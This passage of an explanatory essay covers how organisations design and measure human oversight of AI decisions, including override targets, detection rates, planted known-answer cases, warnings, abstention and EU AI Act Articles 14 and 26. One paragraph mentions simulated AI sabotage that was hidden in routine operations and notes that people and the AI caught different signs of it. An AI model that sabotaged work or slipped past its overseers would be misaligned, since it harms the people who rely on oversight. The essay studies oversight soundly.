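Accuracy was therefore highest when people made some but not all of the decisions. In a sample of the statements, the best policy gave people about 45 percent of them to decide. This middle-level peak is in the share of cases that people decide, not in how often they follow advice. The peak also depends on which cases people get. Giving them a random 45 percent, with the AI's help, would have been about 72.8 percent accurate, which is lower than leaving everything to the AI.

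Almost all the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing people the AI's probabilities on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A statistical model that combined the AI's probabilities with people's own ratings reached only 75.3 percent, so there was little useful information left to use.

People lost accuracy on the easier cases mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight people gave the AI's probabilities would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident.

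Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50 percent. This supports Dell'Acqua's finding about effort. But the lower effort only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information, so it explains little of the lost accuracy. In this experiment, participants lost less accuracy through complacency than through unwillingness to defer to the AI.

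The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other cases they receive. This assumption could fail if people tire when every case is hard. Still, predictions from the first stage came within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if it could search the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4 percent of the statements. The best policy would still leave 13.9 percent of them to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For GPT-4o, the calculated gain was 2.3 points. If people decided everything with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83 percent. The researchers did not test these predictions on people, who might treat Sol's probabilities differently.

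The remaining gain of less than half a point is too small to trust, given the errors in the reference answers. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, they found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### When the AI's confidence is a poor guide

Selective automation works only if an AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that this often isn't so. They gave questions to more than 420 people recruited online and, separately, to GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The questions tested specialist knowledge, fact-checking, understanding long texts and spotting deception.

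On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time. The most common answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9 percent of the time. The researchers tried several rules for using people's answers when the AI was unsure, and the best reached 69.3 percent. That is about four more right answers than the AI gave alone, far too few to rule out chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The rules fell far short of this because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

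Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. On the 122 of these questions that they used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right. The 5.3-point increase when it was wrong was not statistically significant.

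The researchers see this difference as a sign of over-reliance. But a right suggestion will help more than a wrong one however carefully people check, and the wrong ones did not make people less accurate than they were working alone. The way people used the suggestions is better evidence. They tended to settle on the first one even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions they used the suggestions to avoid checking for themselves.

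In another version, the AI split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't improve accuracy at detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI would produce subtasks about gardening advice. Nobody had to consider whether the speaker was being deceptive, so people couldn't correct the AI's mistakes about that.

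### Reasons to keep people involved anyway

An overseer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the worst mistakes. Suppose an AI reading 1,000 scans misses 4 cancers and recommends 16 needless follow-ups, which makes 20 mistakes. With a radiologist overseeing it, the pair makes 28 mistakes, but only 1 is a missed cancer. If a needless follow-up does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 20, the AI alone causes 96 units and the pair causes 47.

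Agarwal, Xu and their colleagues counted every wrong answer equally in their experiments, so their results can't show whether people prevent severe mistakes in particular. Where researchers know how much harm each kind of mistake does, they could use Agarwal's method to minimise harm instead of maximising accuracy. The best policy might then be to give people some cases where the AI is quite confident but a mistake would be disastrous.

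An AI that was more accurate than its overseers can also lose that advantage when conditions change. Selective automation is vulnerable to this because nobody checks the cases on which the AI is confident. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy on its most confident cases drops from 95 to 70 percent, its stated confidence may not drop. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI when conditions shift slowly, but they need new cases with known answers to do so. Someone therefore has to keep checking a sample of the confident cases, even if the checks don't improve the decisions on those cases.

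Having a person make every decision does not reliably protect against a decline in the AI's accuracy. When the chess AI in Liu's study suddenly got worse, most of the participants' final choices became poor and improved only slightly over the remaining trials.

A third argument is that if a hundred hospitals use the same AI, a flaw in it can cause the same mistake in all of them, whereas a hundred radiologists are less likely to share a blind spot. Human judgment protects against these shared mistakes only if people and the AI fail on different cases, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided ratings correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20, after accounting for whether the statement was true). But in Xu's study, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, compared with the roughly 15 percent expected if their failures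 had been independent, because many questions were hard for both.

Even so, in simulated cases of AI sabotage, people noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Showing people the AI's output first may lose the benefit of these different strengths. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that if an AI leaves out a hazard because its task didn't mention it, a trusting overseer will probably miss the hazard too. The studies of mammograms and cockpit alarms make this plausible, but the argument is not a test of how people behave with such an AI.

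Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports their view that an AI cannot accept risk, take responsibility for the outcome or weigh a patient's individual circumstances. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, similarly objects that the *JAMA* article neglects what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, and expects patients to keep valuing it.

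These are mostly claims about what people owe one another, so experiments on accuracy can't refute them. The claims also don't establish that a doctor should make every diagnosis. A hospital could hold its head of radiology responsible for a system that reads routine scans without a doctor's review, while doctors discuss the results with patients and help them choose a treatment. If the hospital instead requires a doctor to approve each reading, and the AI is more accurate than the doctor, some patients may be misdiagnosed when the AI alone would have been right.

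## How should human oversight of deployed AI be designed?

An organisation that deploys AI should judge its human oversight by how many of the AI's mistakes people catch, how many of its correct outputs they wrongly override, and how much time they spend. Setting a target for how often people override or use the AI can make decisions worse. Several of the many methods researchers have tested to improve oversight seem mainly to change how often people follow the AI, without helping them tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

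### The same target at two hospitals

A manager who believes that moderate engagement is best might tell radiologists to override the AI on 10 percent of scans, to show that they are paying attention. The table applies this target to two invented hospitals, where the AI answers a yes-or-no question about each scan. The radiologists at both hospitals are equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ = 2). In every 1,000 answers, they override the 100 that look most doubtful to them.

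| Per 1,000 scans | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the AI makes | 150 | 20 |
| Mistakes the radiologists correct | 78 | 15 |
| Right answers they spoil | 22 | 85 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 85% | 98% |
| Accuracy with the 10% target | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Override rate that would be best | about 11% | about 0.5% |

The target is nearly ideal at the first hospital but produces 70 extra mistakes per 1,000 scans at the second. There, even a radiologist who found all 20 of the AI's mistakes would have to change 80 correct answers to wrong ones to reach the target, leaving accuracy at 92 percent.

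People can also meet an override target without reviewing any cases. A radiologist at the first hospital who overrode 100 scans at random would meet the manager's target but reduce accuracy from 85 to 78 percent. Setting a maximum override rate is no safer than setting a minimum. If a faulty update made the second hospital's AI wrong on 20 percent of scans, a rule against overriding more than 10 percent would leave at least half of the mistakes uncorrected. Targets for use have a similar flaw, because telling staff to consult the AI on 80 percent of cases doesn't direct them to the cases where it helps.

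The override rate is still worth recording, because a sudden change in it needs explaining. If it falls from 6 percent to 1 percent in a month, the AI may have improved, the patients may have changed, or the radiologists may have stopped checking its advice, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Three numbers to measure instead

The first two numbers are the share of the AI's mistakes that people catch and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. An organisation needs both to find out whether a remedy has made people better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct outputs or has only changed how readily they override it.

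Suppose that an AI is right on 95 percent of scans and that a hospital tries two remedies, a warning and a training course. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Detection rate | Wrongful-override rate | d′ | Change in right answers per 1,000 scans, compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either remedy | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | +11 |
| After the warning | 76% | 6% | 2.3 | −19 |
| After the training | 76% | 2% | 2.8 | +19 |

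The warning only made the radiologists quicker to override the AI, and because the AI is usually right, most of the extra overrides rejected correct answers. A manager who measured only the detection rate would miss this and think the two remedies equally good. The warning could still be worthwhile if missed cancers do far more harm than needless follow-ups, but the hospital should then make that choice openly, knowing how much accuracy it would lose.

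The third number is the time spent checking. If each scan takes one minute to check, the radiologists in the first row spend almost 17 hours on 1,000 scans to gain 11 right answers, or about an hour and a half for each. The hospital can compare that with what they would achieve in the same time on other work.

Measuring how often AI advice corrects people's mistakes, as well as how often it misleads them, can change how we interpret an experiment. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone (46 percent), which the researchers regard as over-reliance. When the AI was right, people corrected only 200 of the 481 answers they had got wrong alone (42 percent). The similar rates suggest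 that people could barely tell good suggestions from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent, but accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 77.5 percent, so making them more suspicious of the AI would probably have lowered their accuracy.

Organisations can estimate the detection rate in real work by having experts review a sample of decisions afterwards. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes such a review in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. The final notes included 67 of those recommendations, so clinicians kept out about 42 percent.

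More than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the record, even though clinicians had seemed hard to influence because they left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all encounters. Some of the 67 harmful recommendations may have matched what a clinician had already written, in which case the AI supported a mistake but did not cause it.

### Known-answer cases

When an AI rarely makes mistakes, reviewing ordinary work is a slow way to measure how often people catch them. At the second hospital, 1,000 scans contain only 20 mistakes, and some may go undiscovered for years. The hospital can measure detection sooner by mixing in cases with known answers. These could be old scans with biopsy results, some paired with a correct AI answer and some with a wrong one. The radiologist reads them without knowing they are tests, and the software reveals this after the decision, before anything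 reaches a patient's record.

The hospital needs far more correct outputs than wrong ones for this measurement. If radiologists catch 60 of 100 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent, which is precise enough for many purposes. But if they override 2 of 100 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to 7 percent, and whether their oversight helps or harms depends on where in that range it falls. Measuring a wrongful-override rate of about 2 percent to within 1 point takes roughly 750 correct outputs. Many of these can come from ordinary work, once the true answers are known.

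Planted mistakes should be rare enough not to change how people behave. Radiologists who see as many mistakes as those in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion* describes may become more careful than they are at work. If a hospital's AI is normally wrong 5 percent of the time and the hospital spreads 100 planted mistakes over 10,000 ordinary scans, the error rate radiologists see will rise to about 6 percent, an increase they are unlikely to notice. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would need 200 working days to read them all, so the hospital may have to measure whole departments instead of individuals.

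The planted mistakes should also resemble the AI's real ones. Mistakes that an engineer invents may be too easy to spot. The AI's past mistakes are more realistic, but somebody caught most of the known ones, so using them may still make oversight look better than it is. Testing the AI on old cases with independent answers would find mistakes that everyone missed at the time.

### Practice with failures

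Known-answer cases can also serve as drills, which tell a radiologist within seconds about a mistake that she might otherwise never discover.

Some evidence suggests that people check an AI's advice better if they experience its failures early. In the spacecraft simulation, an early failure protected people against a later one, and they still accepted the aid's correct diagnoses. They seem to have become better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to follow the aid. In other tasks, the effect may be less selective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which a bad first impression made people follow an AI less, and notes that it could also make them too reluctant to use it.

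A drill should cover each way the system can fail, because the AutoCAMS participants who practised with missing alarms got no better at spotting wrong diagnoses. It should also include outputs that are surprising but correct. If every surprising output in a drill is wrong, people will learn to reject surprising outputs, including some of the AI's most valuable ones. These experiments lasted hours, so hospitals that introduce drills would still have to find out how often to repeat them.

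### Warnings about error

Warnings take less effort than drills, and Vicente and Matute found in three experiments that they helped. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and judged whether tissue samples came from patients with a fictitious disease. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse, depending on the group. An AI advised participants on 60 samples and made the same kind of mistake each time it erred. They then judged 25 more alone.

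In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was right 80 percent of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the first group followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations and was less likely to keep making its characteristic mistake after the AI was gone. In the second experiment, a general message that AI systems can make errors and be biased also made participants less likely to keep making the AI's mistake without it.

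The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. People who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group. Removing the AI was therefore the best remedy for this task, because participants could do the job well by looking at the colours.

A warning of this kind doesn't indicate which outputs are wrong, so it can help people tell good advice from bad only if it makes them look harder and looking harder reveals the mistake, as it did here. Where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is on a mammogram, a warning may just make people follow the AI less often. Kokje reports that in earlier face-matching experiments, telling people that an AI was more or less accurate changed how often they followed it, even though its real accuracy stayed the same. Organisations should therefore measure how often the system makes mistakes, tell overseers that figure, and update it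 when the system changes.

### Prompts that force people to think first

Some remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt people before they can accept an AI's output. They include prompts to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, delays, and questions about why the AI might be wrong. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that these interventions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the 2021 study also found that people tended to dislike the interventions that worked best.

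Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The interventions were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some participants also had to give feedback on the AI's suggestions, and others had to answer the AI's questions about them. Required feedback significantly increased the researchers' measure of engagement (p = 0.006) but did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.674). The questions did not significantly improve accuracy either (p = 0.302). The researchers suspect that both aids may have harmed performance by demanding too much effort. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed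 a modest benefit.

Extra work meant to make people check more carefully can also have the opposite effect. When Beck and colleagues required participants to correct any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures and let more mistakes through. An overseer should be able to flag a doubtful output with one click and leave the correction to someone else or to a later step.

Effort also limits how much explanations help. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Highlighting the suspicious part of a scan could improve discrimination because it may make the relevant evidence easier to check. Three paragraphs of medical reasoning might take at least as much effort to check as reading the scan unaided.

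None of these findings settles whether behavioural nudges can protect doctors from a language model's mistakes. The 2026 trial with 72 physicians examines that question. Its results under bad advice should be read alongside those under good advice, as Liu recommends for all such studies.

### Should the person or the AI go first?

One reason to ask for a person's answer before showing the AI's is that people find it hard to disregard advice once they have seen it. Kokje cites an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants' judgements about faces moved toward the AI's even when they were told to ignore it. But answering first also gives people an answer to defend.

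Kokje's first experiment tested a mild version of this remedy. Eighty people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. For half the pairs, participants saw its answer immediately, and for the other half they saw it only if they pressed a key, which they did 26.5 percent of the time.

Overall accuracy was about the same whether the AI's answer was always visible or shown only on request. People did slightly better with the answer always visible when the AI was right, and somewhat better having to ask when it was wrong, though the latter difference was not statistically significant on its own. Each participant saw about 148 pairs on which the AI was right and only 12 on which it was wrong, so even a small loss when it was right could cancel a much larger gain when it was wrong. Advice on demand therefore changed how often people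 followed the AI without a net benefit. People also followed the AI more when they had asked for its answer, so those who ask for advice may need as much protection from bad advice as those who receive it automatically.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 clinicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. The clinicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, list where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other entered its own answers into the system first and could then revise them.

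| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the group that saw the AI first and the group that answered first was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. In the group that answered first, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI.

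These results don't show whether either order improved discrimination. The AI scored higher on average than the clinicians, so anything that led them to adopt more of its answers would tend to raise their scores. Clinicians who answer first may be more reluctant to change their answers, and so keep more of their own mistakes. If the AI had been weaker than the clinicians, that reluctance could have made answering first the better order.

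The trial also suggests that asking people first may not yield two independent opinions, which is the usual argument for doing it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when the AI went first and 48 percent when the clinician did. The AI seems to have been influenced by the diagnoses that clinicians typed in, so its agreement may not be independent confirmation.

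Designers can keep the clinician's answer from influencing the AI's by having the AI analyse the case before it receives that answer, even if the clinician sees the analysis only later. Recording the two answers separately also lets the organisation check which answer was right when they differed. It needs to know this before deciding whether the clinician or the AI should have the final say.

### Confidence displays and abstention

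Showing the AI's confidence can help people tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones because, unlike a warning, confidence differs from one output to the next. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). However, only 18 people saw this display, and everyone had already answered each question twice, so part of the improvement might have come from considering the question a third time.

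As with selective automation, the benefit of showing the AI's confidence depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable measures of confidence are harder to compute for large language models than for earlier predictive systems. Before showing anyone the confidence scores, an organisation can test them on cases whose answers it already knows. If the AI is right on 90 percent of the outputs it marks as nearly certain and 89 percent of those it marks as doubtful, the scores will only distract people.

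Even informative scores may not help people catch the AI's errors. Kokje reviews three face-matching studies in which the AI gave a similarity rating with its verdict or in place of it. One found a marginal improvement, but only when the AI was right, and none found that the ratings protected people from wrong advice.

An AI can also abstain, withholding its advice on some cases. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases but on only 50 of the 100 where it is least confident. If it gives no answer on those 100, 94 percent of the answers it does give are right. If people then get 70 of the 100 right themselves and accept all the AI's other answers, the total number of correct answers rises to 920. This is close to selective automation, except that people can still override the AI on the other 900 cases.

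*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people treat an AI's advice differently when it sometimes abstains. The researchers randomly assigned participants making a series of personal finance decisions to an AI that always gave advice or to one that sometimes abstained. Because the abstentions were random and both AIs gave advice of the same quality, any difference had to come from people's reaction to the abstentions.

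People who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes abstained than from one that advised on every decision, while people who rated it low tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the first effect to a lighter mental burden, since confident people no longer had to weigh the AI's view against their own every time. Confident people's acceptance of constant advice declined over the session even though the advice was always sound, but it declined less when the AI sometimes abstained.

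The advice was always sound, so the experiment could show whether people followed it more or less often, but not whether they got better or worse at spotting bad advice. For confident people, accepting more of the advice was an improvement, and an exploratory analysis suggests that their accuracy rose. With a less reliable AI, the same change could lead them to accept more mistakes. Confident people are also not necessarily the most skilled, so a hospital could not assume that its best radiologists would react as these participants did.

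### Holding overseers accountable

The effect of holding people accountable for their decisions depends on what they think they must answer for. Accountability for overall performance made no significant difference to Mosier's pilots. When others could see Almog's freelancers switching, the freelancers followed the AI's advice less but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

An employer should therefore evaluate overseers by their results on cases with known answers, not by how often they agree with the AI. It should count both accepting the AI's wrong answers and overriding its correct ones as errors. A radiologist who is blamed only for accepting wrong answers has an incentive to override the AI too often, while one who is blamed only for departing from its answers has an incentive to override it too rarely.

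### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14, reproduced in its current form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and many that form part of medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put their names on them, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

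Article 14 requires a provider to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The article doesn't set a minimum override rate, so an employer can't cite it as the reason for imposing one.

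The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

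None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The original date for most of the Act was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

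That law, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changed some related rules. The Commission may now limit how far Article 14 applies to some AI in regulated products if other EU law already gives equal or better protection. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty to give overseers the necessary competence and training remains.

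Official guidance on how to comply is still scarce. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human reviewer is added. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards that would let providers presume they comply had appeared, and it covers quality management.

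The hardest question is what makes oversight effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 demands more than a person's presence, but that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" for setting a threshold. It also argues that overseers need not take part in every decision, as long as they can intervene. On that reading, Article 14 would allow an AI to decide alone the cases it handles most reliably, although other laws may still require a person to take part in some of them.

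Providers may be tempted to show that they comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, by listing features. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions, such as whether the system offers several alternative outputs and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions are sensible, but a provider could answer them well without knowing how many mistakes overseers catch. For example, when Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, it helped them significantly only where the AI was already right. A warning label might satisfy a literal reading of "remain aware", but the participants Vicente and Matute warned still did worse than people without AI.

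Article 14 does specify one procedure, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. If each person would catch 60 percent of false matches and wrongly reject 2 percent of true ones, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 84 percent and wrongly reject about 4 percent. They would therefore be better than one person at telling true matches from false ones. The gain would be smaller if both found the same faces confusing, or if the second person saw the first one's verdict. Skitka's two-person crews, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals.

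Deployers will also have much of the data they need to measure oversight, because Article 26 requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would often be too short for a hospital. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may not be discovered for two years, and the hospital can record it as a miss by both only if it still has a record of what each decided.
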